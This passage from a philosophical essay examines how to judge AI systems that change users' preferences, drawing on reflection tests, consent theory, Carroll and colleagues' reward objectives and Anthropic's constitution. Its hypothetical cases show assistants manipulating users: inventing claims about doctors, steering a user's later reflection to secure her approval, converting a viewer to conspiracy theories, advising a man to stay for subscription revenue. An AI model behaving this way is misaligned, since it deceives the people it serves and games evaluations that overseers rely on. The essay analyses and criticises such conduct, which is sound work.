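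Christman's solution is the condition about distorting factors, which the later essay describes as factors that "guarantee that the self-appraisal in question has a particular result". The condition works for torture and drugs. It is much less clear how it applies to Beth, whose dean had her values replaced with Ann's. The brainwashers did not damage her ability to reflect. She approves of her devotion to philosophy because she judges it by values that favour philosophy, and so does Ann. If having such values counts as guaranteeing the result, Ann's reflection is distorted too, and if it doesn't, Beth passes the test. A defender of Christman could say that Beth's reflection is distorted because of how she acquired her values, but then the verdict depends on a judgement about her history, which the reflection test was supposed to let her make.

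The 2009 version also asks whether the value fits a person's identity over time. Beth's life story has an abrupt break in the middle, but religious converts describe such breaks with pride. An assistant that worked on Alice for a year would leave no break, and she could tell a smooth story in which she gradually learned to relax.

Distortion is easier to detect when it targets the reflection itself. The assistant might have told Alice that anyone who asks how she came to enjoy burgers is trying to shame her, which gives her a reason to dismiss the question when the evaluator asks it. The evaluator could find such messages in a transcript and would then be justified in discounting her answer, without judging whether her new values are good.

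Thorough influence also makes an objection from Alice stronger evidence than her approval. The assistant's influence made her more likely to approve, so if she still objects once the shock has passed, her objection deserves a good deal of weight. Her continued approval deserves less weight the more the assistant influenced the standards she judges by.

### Writers who object to the distortion and keep the text

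The reflection discussed so far is imagined. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tried a modest form of actual reflection by telling some people how AI tends to misrepresent them and then letting them choose. They worked with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers in the UK across three studies, and used further readers to measure trust and persuasion.

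In the main study, 1,501 writers each responded to three political proposals by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the list or the writer's full text. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose between it and their own. Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time. They preferred it outright in 63 per cent of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

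Readers who didn't know that AI was involved rated the paragraphs on 29 dimensions. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident than their unaided writing did. The AI paragraphs also seemed 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. Writers seemed more hopeful, less angry, better educated, richer and much more likely to be native English speakers. The distortions were smaller, but still present, when the AI worked from the writer's full paragraph. Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions with writers' self-reports and found that the AI made the impressions less accurate.

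The researchers asked the writers how acceptable they would find each kind of change. On a scale where 50 means ambivalent, ratings averaged 80.8 for appearing clearer and 35 for appearing more politically extreme. Many writers had therefore chosen, and said they agreed with, text that tended to make them appear more extreme, a change they objected to.

They might not have known how AI affects writing, so a second study showed some of its 669 writers a pop-up notice that they had to acknowledge before editing and again before choosing. Depending on the group, the notice described AI's tendency to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their minds, its tendency to make writing clearer and more relevant, or both. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it, but each group that saw one had fewer than 200 writers, so the study could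 have missed a small effect. Warnings also failed in the autocomplete experiments, though those tested whether people's opinions changed.

The third study tried to remove the distortion. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help. The researchers then trained two reward models on the readers' ratings from the main study. One predicted how extreme an AI paragraph would look to readers. The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would look. The AI produced several candidates, and the system picked one whose predicted extremity was close to the writer's, penalizing overshooting more than undershooting. This cut the average exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. It also cut the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's text outright from 58.9 to 48.8 per cent, probably because the selected paragraphs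 also did less to make the writers seem clear, confident and knowledgeable.

#### Endorsement or a trade-off

On one reading, the writers who saw the notice and kept the AI's text had endorsed it. They knew about the tendency, had finished a version of their own, and chose the AI's version to represent them. They may have had good reasons. In the later experiments, readers trusted writers more and found their paragraphs more persuasive when AI had assisted, and both effects were larger where the AI had distorted more. Someone who wants to persuade people might reasonably accept looking a bit more extreme.

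On the other reading, the writers still objected, but something else outweighed the objection, perhaps most obviously convenience. Röttger and colleagues doubt that convenience explains the preference, because the writers had already done the work of writing their own paragraphs. This is a good argument about the choice between two finished texts, but it is less convincing about the editing, because toning down a sentence takes more effort than leaving it alone. The writers were also taking part in an online study in which nobody they knew would read the result. Clarity may have outweighed the objection too, in which case they could have preferred the text without endorsing the part they objected to.

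As with the warnings about autocomplete, a writer could accept the notice but assume her own paragraph was an exception, because the notice described only what AI *tends* to do. Her choice would then be no evidence of what she would think if she reflected on how her own views had been distorted.

Better experiments could separate these readings. Researchers could show each writer how readers had rated her two paragraphs, so that she knew what the AI had done to her own writing. They could then offer her, at the press of a button, a third version as clear as the AI's but no more extreme than her own. If she still picked the more extreme one, it would be hard to deny that she endorsed it. If she switched, she had been putting up with the exaggeration for the sake of clarity. The reward-model study doesn't settle the matter, because its less extreme paragraphs were also somewhat less clear.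 Researchers could also ask writers for their opinion of the proposal a second time. Reading a more forceful paragraph may have moved some writers' opinions towards it, in which case the AI would be partly responsible for their saying "this reflects my opinion".

### Idealised reflection

The writers reflected for a few seconds on a general warning, which is much less reflection than Christman has in mind. Some philosophers and AI researchers go much further and ask what a person would want under ideal conditions. The best-known proposal in AI alignment is Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he wanted an AI to predict what we would choose if we knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together, rather than be programmed with what we *think* we want. The AI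 would make this prediction for humanity as a whole, repeat the process, and look for the desires that converge.

Christman's test is far less demanding. It takes the person's own point of view and doesn't require accurate self-knowledge, so Alice can pass it while being wrong about nutrition and her own motives. Yudkowsky's idealisation would correct such errors. If Alice knew more and thought faster, she would know whether doctors exaggerate, and she might notice that the assistant never disagreed with her on a Friday. But the third condition, that she be more the person she wishes she were, brings the original problem back. After a year with the assistant, Alice wishes she were someone who eats what she likes without fuss, so idealising her in that direction would reinforce the assistant's influence.

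The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects more generally that there are many ways to idealise a person, and they may give different answers. People have conflicting desires, intuitions and habits. Whoever idealises a person has to choose which of these take priority, and so partly creates the values that the idealisation was meant to reveal. We could avoid this if our minds contained a clear statement of our values, because we could then make someone better informed and check that the statement stayed the same.

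The order in which someone learns things could be enough to change their conclusion. One version of Alice might start with medical research on diet and heart disease, and another with memoirs by women who lost decades to dieting, before each reads everything the other has read. The first might see the memoirs as accounts of dieting done badly, while the second might see the research as one more demand on women's attention. They could then disagree about the burger even though both are calm and fully informed.

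Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the correct procedure and finds problems with each. We could pick one without consulting the person, such as giving her all the relevant facts, but she could know all of them and still not know which of two conflicting desires to favour. We could use the procedure she now prefers, but she may have no settled preference, and this option would give her no way to discover that she had chosen badly. Or we could use the procedure that her idealised self would choose, but this is circular. It is also too easy to satisfy, since sufficiently thorough brainwashing would convince its victim that brainwashing was the ideal way to reflect.

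One response is to hope that all reasonable procedures reach similar conclusions. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on desires that converge, and it gives no answer where they don't. Carlsmith is willing to tolerate some disagreement. Even if a person's possible idealised selves differ on many things, they may agree in rejecting others, and he suggests treating them as advisers whom she can choose to follow. For example, the two well-read Alices disagree about burgers, but both would probably object to an assistant that made up claims about doctors, so an evaluator could mark the assistant down for the lies while leaving open whether Alice should have kept to her diet.

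### When the AI guides the reflection

When Alice hears that the assistant may have talked her out of her diet, she would naturally open the app and ask it. Suppose it replies warmly. It reminds her how unhappy she was in January but doesn't mention what she asked for when she set it up. It asks whether she feels better now, agrees that she does, and says the important thing is to trust herself. After twenty minutes she feels reassured. The next day she tells the evaluator that she has thought about it and still approves.

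The assistant controlled almost all the conditions that a reflection test has to fix. It selected the information, set the mood, provided the help, and let the conversation end when she was content. Her judgment of its influence is therefore partly a result of that influence. Read literally, Christman's condition about distorting factors would not obviously exclude this, because the assistant only made her approval more likely and did not guarantee it.

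Guidance from an interested party can be useful. A surgeon who made a mistake may be the person best able to explain it, and an assistant could show Alice her original request, list the times it acted against that request, and suggest that she talk to her doctor. But we need to know whether the conversation would have gone differently if the influence had been bad for her. If training has made the assistant reassure people whatever the facts, her renewed approval is almost no evidence that the influence served her.

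Well-meaning developers could make this worse. A company might see that quick ratings are unreliable and instead train its assistant on ratings people give after guided reflection. An assistant that steered the reflection well would then score better than one that left people to think. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, training on simulated users' feedback was enough to produce manipulation that nobody had asked for, and calling the feedback "reflective" would not obviously prevent it.

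A different AI guide would not have the same direct conflict of interest, but it may also lean towards reassurance if its developers trained it on users' approval. A complete record of what the first assistant did would be more useful to Alice than either assistant's summary. The evaluator could also randomly assign similar users to reflect with the assistant, with a person who gains nothing from the outcome, or alone with the record. If approval is common only among users the assistant guided, that is evidence that its guidance produced the approval.

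### Two standards in Anthropic's constitution

The AI company Anthropic has adopted versions of these ideas. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave and which it uses to train them. The constitution accepts that people will rely on Claude for some things, but says it matters a lot whether they would endorse this reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. On manipulation, the constitution says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

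The standard for reliance is a form of counterfactual reflection, but it leaves most details of the test unspecified. Because the standard has to work in the middle of a conversation, the model must predict what the user would endorse. Predicting has one advantage over judging afterwards, because the person can often say what she wants before the AI has influenced her. Alice did, and an assistant that took her request as evidence of what she would endorse would not have supported the fast food. But the standard has a loophole if the predicted reflection can take place after the influence. An assistant able to change Alice's mind could correctly predict that she would later endorse the change. To close this loophole, a developer would have to specify that the AI's own influence must not produce the endorsement.

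The disclosure standard is close to Colburn's idea of covert influence, but the two have different tests. Colburn asks whether the influence depends on the person not knowing about it, whereas Anthropic's standard concerns whether the AI would be comfortable with her knowing. A model that sees nothing wrong with flattery might be comfortable admitting to it. A model also can't disclose an influence it doesn't detect, and it may have trouble noticing a habit of reassurance that training has instilled. The standard will also raise false alarms. For example, an assistant might have a kind reason for not telling a distressed user that it is waiting for her to calm down before raising a painful subject. Anthropic presents the standard as a warning sign, which seems right. Even when a model is willing to disclose an influence, the user learns nothing about it unless the model does so.

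An assistant can meet one of these standards and fail the other. If Alice's assistant had told her it was going to ignore her request because she seemed happier eating burgers, it would have been open about what it was doing, but the Alice who made the request would not have endorsed it. Diana's trainer might secretly time its nudges for when she was least able to refuse. It might well be unwilling to tell her, but once she was fit and cheerful, she might hear the whole story and thank it.

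## Whether the person before or after the change should judge it

Diana before her AI trainer's nudges and Diana afterwards disagree about whether the trainer treated her well, so a reflection test will give different results depending on which one reflects. An evaluator has to decide how much weight each deserves. Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before AI, when they asked whether it can be right to interfere with someone who objects now but will be grateful later.

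### Consent that comes afterwards

In a 1972 article on paternalism, Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will one day see that they were wise. Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) developed this idea into a general theory. She defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference mainly for the person's own welfare, and argues that such acts are justified by that person's consent, given before or after the interference. If you drag a stranger off a bridge that is about to collapse, and she thanks you once she sees the danger, you have probably done her no wrong.

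A view like this has trouble with consent that the interference itself produced. A cult that kidnaps a man and brainwashes him until he is glad of it also has his later consent. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) lists "mind control" among the four most serious objections to relying on consent after the fact. We can't discount all consent that the interference helped to cause, because the woman on the bridge would not be alive to consent if you had left her there. But she thanks you because the bridge was unsafe and she wants to live, as she did before you touched her, while the brainwashed man approves by standards that his kidnappers gave him. Later consent therefore deserves the most weight when the person gives it by standards that the interference didn't change. Alice's approval passes this check if she still values her health and has learned that burgers don't harm it,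 but fails if the assistant taught her not to care about her health.

Chwang's general defence is that whatever can go wrong with later consent can go wrong with earlier consent too. Wishful thinking can make people too ready to accept what is coming, just as nostalgia can make them too ready to accept what has happened. One could extend this reply to mind control, since a surgeon could brainwash a patient into signing the form before an operation. So consent is not defective merely because it comes later. But an operation can't cause a signature that precedes it, so the surgeon has to commit a separate wrong, the brainwashing, to get one. An assistant that relies on later consent can change a person and win her consent to the change by the same act. It can also make its own predictions of consent come true.

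Chwang adds that consenting to something is different from being glad of it, because consenting means giving up any claim to complain. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knew that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. You can be glad he did it and still demand that he pay for the bag. A survey that measures only whether Alice is glad will miss any complaint she has about the assistant's methods.

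### When later gladness is reasonable

People often make decisions by predicting what they will be glad to have done. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when this is sound. It seems fine when someone decides to work on a paper instead of seeing a film because she will be glad tomorrow that she did. It fails if she is considering a drug that would make her choose terribly and feel happy about it, or if misleading evidence will cause her gladness. Reasoning from the converted Bob's gladness probably fails too.

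Harman focuses more on cases where the later gladness is reasonable but reasoning from it to the choice is still a mistake. In one example, a fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby. She knows she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. That future preference will be reasonable, because she will love a particular person who would not otherwise exist. But she doesn't love that person yet, so the preference isn't reasonable for her now, and she should wait. If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that instead.

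Harman rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, on which if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference in future, and you will be in no worse a position to judge, you should have that preference already. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible because beliefs are meant to be true, and the truth stays the same while a person learns more, whereas what it is reasonable for a person to want can change with whom they love and what sort of person they have become. Harman also applies her argument to parents who decide not to have their baby's deafness treated. That example assumes that being deaf is worse than hearing, which many deaf people dispute, but the teenager's case is enough to refute the principle.

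This result goes beyond manipulation. A person's approval can be fully their own and still give an evaluator very weak evidence about the AI. Suppose an assistant talks a man out of taking a job abroad in order to keep him as a subscriber. He stays, marries a colleague and has a daughter. Years later he learns why the assistant advised him as it did, and he is still glad that he stayed. His gladness is his own, but it is about his daughter, and it is not evidence that the advice was good or that the assistant was entitled to give it.

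One way to judge how much weight a person's later approval deserves is to ask what they would have said if things had gone the other way. If Alice would have been just as glad had the assistant kept her to her diet, her gladness about the burgers gives no reason to prefer what the assistant did. If she would have bitterly regretted the diet, her gladness counts for more. Even then, Harman thinks her own examples give some reason to doubt that we should choose whatever we would be glad to have done and would regret not having done.

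### Changes that one cannot judge in advance

The earlier self can also be a poor judge. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say that life as a vampire is wonderful but that a human can't understand it. You can't imagine what it is like, so your reluctance is poorly informed. But your friends' enthusiasm may show only that vampires like being vampires. Paul thinks that having a first child is a choice of this kind. She suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become, rather than because they expect to prefer it.

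That suggestion makes sense for someone who knows she is choosing. Alice never got to decide whether to find out what it would be like to stop worrying about her diet. Curiosity can't justify an assistant changing people without telling them.

The same difficulty affects public policy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler popularized "nudges", which are changes in how options are presented that steer people without forbidding anything. They proposed that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves. In a 2019 paper, Paul and Sunstein examined what happens to this standard when a nudge changes the people who judge it. A canteen might serve vegetarian food unless diners ask for meat, for example, and find after a year that most of them prefer vegetarian food. If serving meat by default would have led the same diners to prefer meat, both policies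 meet the standard, and the canteen can't use it to choose between them. It would need some other way to judge which policy is better for the diners.

Agnes Callard gives the best reason for sometimes siding with the later self. Her book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work towards a value they only partly understand, as Daniel did when he kept going to jazz concerts that bored him. They regard their present values as incomplete and take their standard from the person they are trying to become. It would be perverse to trust Daniel's judgment from when the concerts bored him over his judgment once he can hear what is good about the music.

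But an aspirant defers to the self she is working towards, not to whichever self she ends up as. Bob wasn't trying to become a conspiracy theorist. Alice was trying to become a person who eats well, so Callard's view favors the judgment of a later Alice who never came to exist. Diana's case depends on how she came to have the trainer, which the example omits. If she installed it because she hoped to become someone who enjoys exercise, her later thanks should count for more than if the app came with her phone.

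### A model in which the judge can change

Carroll and colleagues state the problem mathematically to show exactly what each choice of judge would lead an AI to do. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step $t$, the world is in some state $s_t$, the AI takes an action $a_t$, the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and a fixed reward function $R$ scores what happened. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

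Their version adds the person's cognitive state, $\theta_t$, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what the AI does, including her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. The AI's action now affects both the next state of the world and the next state of the person, according to the probabilities

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

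Any version of the person can score any step, including steps at which she will be, or would have been, a different version of herself. For example, Bob already has an opinion about what the system should show him if he ever becomes a conspiracy theorist.

In this notation, the no-AI baseline is how the person would develop under a policy of doing nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. The AI's policy, $\pi$, influences her over $H$ steps if

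$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

that is, if it changes the possible paths of her cognitive state or their probabilities. An objective creates an *incentive* to influence her if every policy that maximises it does so. If developers rewarded an AI only for behaving randomly, and random behaviour happened to change people's preferences, the objective would still create an incentive in this sense.

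Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. When a situation isn't ambiguous, some policy is best according to all of them, so nobody needs to decide whether the person before or after the change should judge.

#### Bob in numbers

Bob's situation is ambiguous. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob gives 10 to a step where the system does nothing and −100 to a step where it shows him conspiracy theories. The converted Bob gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to conspiracy theories. Diana's case has the same structure and numbers, so we can use hers.

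Suppose we let Bob judge each step as the person he is when it happens. The first dose of conspiracy content costs 100, because the original Bob is still the judge. Every later dose earns 100. Over $H$ steps, always showing him conspiracies therefore scores

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200,$$

while never showing them scores $10H$. Over two steps, leaving him alone wins by 20 to 0. Over three, converting him wins by 100 to 30, and the gap keeps growing. The original Bob would condemn every one of those steps. Over ten steps the totals are as follows.

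| Who judges the ten steps | Always show conspiracies | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 100 |
| The original Bob | −1,000 | 100 |
| The converted Bob | 1,000 | −1,000 |

Someone might object that the first row treats the two Bobs' scores as if they were on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues agree that both this and adding up a person's welfare moment by moment are contested. One could also say that if conversion were so terrible, the original Bob should have scored it far below −100. But if he may lower his score to prevent the conversion, the converted Bob may raise his own to secure it, and each could keep adjusting his score in response to the other without end.

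The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for cases with two possible outlooks, where the AI can cause a one-way change from one to the other and its actions have certain effects. If the changed person can be kept even slightly more satisfied on average than the original, judging moment by moment gives the AI an incentive to change him once it plans far enough ahead, because a small permanent gain eventually outweighs any initial loss.

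Having a system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives, but not all. In another of their examples, misleading headlines win clicks immediately but erode readers' trust later. A system will choose these headlines if it plans only one step ahead, but not if it plans further.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores they count. They try each on several examples. In one, adapted from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. The table shows what each objective recommends for Derek and for a Bob who has not yet been converted.

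| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as he is at each step | Convert him | Leave him alone | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Convert him | Encourage poetry until the last step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Keep him writing | Can lock preferences in, or serve an ambition he has lost |
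| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have been at each step without the AI | Leave him alone | Keep him writing | Gives up on helping people's preferences improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI must not alter how his preferences develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Forbids good influence along with bad |
| Myopic reward | The person at each step, with the AI looking only one step ahead | Leave him alone | Keep him writing | Makes the AI less capable and still allows quick influence |
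| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version he could become, each comparing the AI with inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | May permit nothing but inaction |

Several of these resemble existing systems or proposals. Recommender systems that learn from clicks approximate real-time reward, because users click according to their preferences at that moment. The privileged version could be an idealised self, like the one Coherent Extrapolated Volition describes.

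#### If the initial self judges

Letting the initial self judge protects Bob as long as the system meets him before his conversion. If it meets him afterwards, it will treat his conspiracy-theorist self as the authority and keep him that way. If he drifts back to his original outlook, the best policy under this objective is to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Periodically re-asking people for their preferences may not help, because someone the system has kept in one frame of mind will repeat what he said before.

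They also describe a cooking game in which a robot works alongside a human player. At first the player cares only about the score and about delivering finished dishes, but doing any task makes her like it more. A robot that served her initial preferences would have a reason to stop her from ever picking up an onion, in case she came to enjoy it. A robot that served her preferences as they were at each moment would have a reason to get her to like delivering onions, because each dish needs three and she would have more to enjoy. It could block the plates until she gave in and took up onions. Neither objective requires the robot to consider whether the new taste would be good for her.

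An AI that judges by the initial self may still change that self. The young Derek gives poetry higher scores, so the assistant turns him into a poet who hates his life and then keeps him at it. His case is the strongest reason not to treat Alice's first request as final. If her diet had made her miserable and she had changed her mind without the assistant's help, it would be cruel to hold her to the request forever.

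#### If the final self judges

Giving the final self authority avoids lock-in but rewards manipulation even more directly than judging moment by moment. With a single step to play, doing nothing leaves the original Bob to judge the outcome, and he gives it 10, while converting him leaves the converted Bob, who gives it 100. The original Bob's objection subtracted 100 under real-time reward, but here it doesn't count because he is no longer there to make it.

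There is a legitimate reason to use this objective, since people often understand an experience better once it is over. Daniel is surely the better judge of his jazz concerts in hindsight. But hindsight helps only if what happened in between improved the person's judgement, or at least left it unchanged, and an objective that counts only the final score doesn't check whether it did.

#### If every possible self must agree

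ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. The AI may adopt a policy only if every version of the person expects it to be at least as good as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta.$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total score that version $\theta$ expects from policy $\pi$. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one for which any alternative that is better for one version is worse for another. This approach is appealing because, if every version of the person would welcome the influence, it is hard to say on whose behalf anyone could object.

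The drawback is that each self gets a veto. The original Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, which is welcome, but the tired Diana also vetoes the nudges, and a bored pupil could veto school. The condition covers every self the AI could bring about, so even selves that don't exist yet get a veto. Suppose the AI could send Bob careful rebuttals of conspiracy theories, which he would like to read. If it could also turn him into someone who would hate the rebuttals, that hypothetical Bob's veto would block them.

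Unanimity can also permit influence that looks bad. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always falls one short of his target, so the AI could get him to two by frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three. This would raise his score by his original standards from −1 to a perfect 0. By his new standards, he would score his life at −5 because he is anxious and still short of his target. ParetoUD permits the scare because every version of Charlie would rather drink two units than one. The reward functions score what happens to him but not what he becomes, so his original self has no way to object to becoming anxious. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that future models should let people directly evaluate changes in their own reward functions.

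### Why the numbers cannot identify legitimate change

Each of these objectives is a rule that takes the structure of a situation (its states, actions, probabilities and scores) and returns a policy. Since Bob's and Diana's situations have the same structure, any such rule returns the same policy for both. Carroll and colleagues show that if the system should leave Bob alone and the trainer should nudge Diana, every rule of this kind gets at least one of them wrong. They don't prove anything about which influence is legitimate.

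The model does leave something out, as Carroll and colleagues partly accept. If the conspiracy videos deceive Bob and the trainer tells Diana the truth, a better model would record this, and the two cases would no longer have the same structure. But the dispute is about what to record. Someone has to decide that deception matters, or that it matters whether Diana could have slowed or stopped the change (Ammann's criterion), before anyone can put either into the model. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that developers could get people to express all the relevant information as scores.

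It is equally unhelpful to treat the person's cognitive state as one more feature of the world and go back to a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that this can always be done once someone has chosen how to weigh the different selves, by giving the AI a full record of events and scoring that record at the end. But their proof doesn't show how to make that choice. The philosophical arguments suggest that to make it, we would need to know whether the later self judges by standards the influence didn't change, whether the earlier self was seeking the change, and how the change came about.

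### A constraint that looks back from the end

Kanwal and Tran call their proposal "constructive alignment". They would have an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints on how it may change her. The one they name reflective endorsement requires that

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}},$$

where $\tau$ is everything that happened, $\theta_T$ is the person's preference state at the end, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back. Dissatisfaction is high if she can see a readily available alternative that she would have preferred. The limit $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ sets how much of it the AI may cause. Kanwal and Tran want to stop AI systems from serving momentary wants that people later regret, and the constraint would do that for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling.

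On its own, the constraint has the same flaw as final reward. After his conversion, Bob has no regrets, so his dissatisfaction is zero. The constraint therefore restricts an AI less when the AI is better at changing people.

Two of the other constraints partly make up for this. Epistemic integrity forbids the AI from making the beliefs that shape a person's preferences less accurate. It would rule out converting Bob with falsehoods, or Alice's assistant telling her, without evidence, that doctors exaggerate. But it would still allow the assistant to soothe her with carefully chosen truths, or to make burgers easier to order than anything else.

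Bounded influence limits how far and how fast her preferences may move from where they would have gone under a baseline policy, $\pi_0$. At each step, the distance is

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

and the AI has to stay within one limit for each step and another for the total. The baseline need not be inaction. For an educational assistant, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing it with a human tutor, which would let the pupil learn to love a subject. However, the constraint regulates the amount of influence and not the kind. A slow manipulation can fit within a budget that a sudden and well-founded change of mind exceeds. The formula also compares *average* preferences. An assistant that was equally likely to make Alice far stricter about food or far more relaxed could leave the average where it was and register as having no influence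 at all. The definition that Carroll and colleagues use would detect this, because it compares the whole range of possible paths.

Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch, leaving open the limits, the distance measure and the baseline. They say a no-intervention baseline is the wrong standard for someone already caught in addiction. They also mention that one could require endorsement over a period, not only at the end. A period that began before the influence would answer the main objection, but it would also restore the tired Diana's veto, so the designers would still have to say how much her objection counts.

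### Permission for how one may be changed

Under all eight objectives, one self or another judges the outcome. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out that people also have preferences about how their preferences should form. They call these *preference-change preferences*, as distinct from meta-preferences, which concern what one's preferences should be. A woman might not mind becoming more conservative as she grows older but object strongly to a recommender system making her so. Franklin and colleagues argue that people's approval of where they end up doesn't always justify the means. Drawing on Colburn, they count manipulation and induced addiction as unacceptable means, and learning and character planning as acceptable ones.

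Such preferences could serve as advance authorisation. When Alice set up her assistant, she could have told it that it could show her medical evidence and argue with her, but must not hide the recipes or bring up her loneliness to win an argument. She could have added that if she ever wanted to drop the diet, it should show her the original request and ask again a week later. On a morning when she felt well rested, Diana could have allowed her trainer to nudge her when she was tired, and told it to stop after two refusals.

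This lets the earlier Alice decide which means the assistant may use and the later Alice decide what to eat. If she gives up the diet because of evidence she had agreed to hear, her instructions don't prevent it, so there is much less danger of lock-in than if her first preference about food were binding. But if the assistant used a forbidden method, her later satisfaction doesn't excuse it. Like prior consent, and unlike later consent, advance authorisation can't be a product of the influence it permits, because that influence hasn't happened yet. It also distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's without requiring an evaluator to decide whether conspiracy theories are worse than exercise.

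The earlier self can still make bad choices about which influences to allow. Someone brought up to distrust outsiders might forbid her assistant ever to show her an argument against her community's beliefs, and that instruction would lock in more than any preference about food. Franklin and colleagues caution, in a related context, that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. The same caution seems right here. An instruction not to manipulate her deserves more deference than an instruction to keep her ignorant, because only the first protects her ability to reconsider.

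Paul's argument also implies that people can't give informed permission for a change they can't imagine, and few could list in advance all the ways software might influence them. A short list of forbidden methods wouldn't cover new ones. Broad permission, such as "help me become a better person", would authorise almost anything. A workable authorisation would probably have to start narrow and let the person widen it as she saw what the assistant did.

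But if Alice can widen the authorisation, the assistant can influence her decision to do so. An assistant that isn't allowed to mention her loneliness could use permitted arguments to persuade her to drop that rule, and then mention her loneliness every night. Constitutions deal with a similar problem by making it harder to change the rules than to act within them. Alice could require a waiting period or a conversation with her doctor before any change that gives the assistant more freedom, and let changes that restrict it take effect immediately. The assistant could still influence her decision, but it would have to persuade her by means she had already accepted, over a period in which other people could also advise her.

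Most users will never write anything like this. They accept the default settings, and if a company treated this as permission to change users, that prior consent would be no better than consent given after the change. For people who have given no instructions, the default should therefore permit only influence that hardly anyone would object to if they learned of it, such as accurate information and open argument. Anything more intrusive should require the person's request.

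## Capability conditions, or what the person can still do and choose

An evaluator could trace how Alice came to approve of her assistant, and ask her earlier and later selves to judge the whole history, without finding out whether she could still go back to eating well. Some philosophers would start with what she can do, because people's attitudes to their own situation can be a poor guide to it.

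In 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, a public health institute surveyed people near Calcutta about their health. Among widowers, 45.6 per cent called their health "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of widows did, and none of them chose "indifferent", the more subjective answer. Yet widows in India tended to be especially deprived of health and nutrition. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, takes this example from Sen, who attributes the widows' answers to "quiet acceptance of deprivation". If a government had allocated doctors by these self-reports, it would have favoured the widowers.

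### What people are able to do

Sen proposed that we judge how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning the things they have a real opportunity to do or be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* contrasts these with functionings, which are what people actually do and are. Someone who is fasting may be as malnourished as someone who is starving, but only the first could eat. A person without legs who is given a bicycle still lacks transport, even if she finds it delightful to own the bicycle. Her delight doesn't show that she wouldn't want transport if she could have it.

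Sen considers the value of options as well as their number, so the chance to vote matters more than a tenth brand of washing powder. An assistant that offers Alice forty kinds of burger may therefore give her less capability than one that offers a single burger and an easy way to cook dinner. Her happiness still counts, because Sen treats being happy as one valuable functioning among others.

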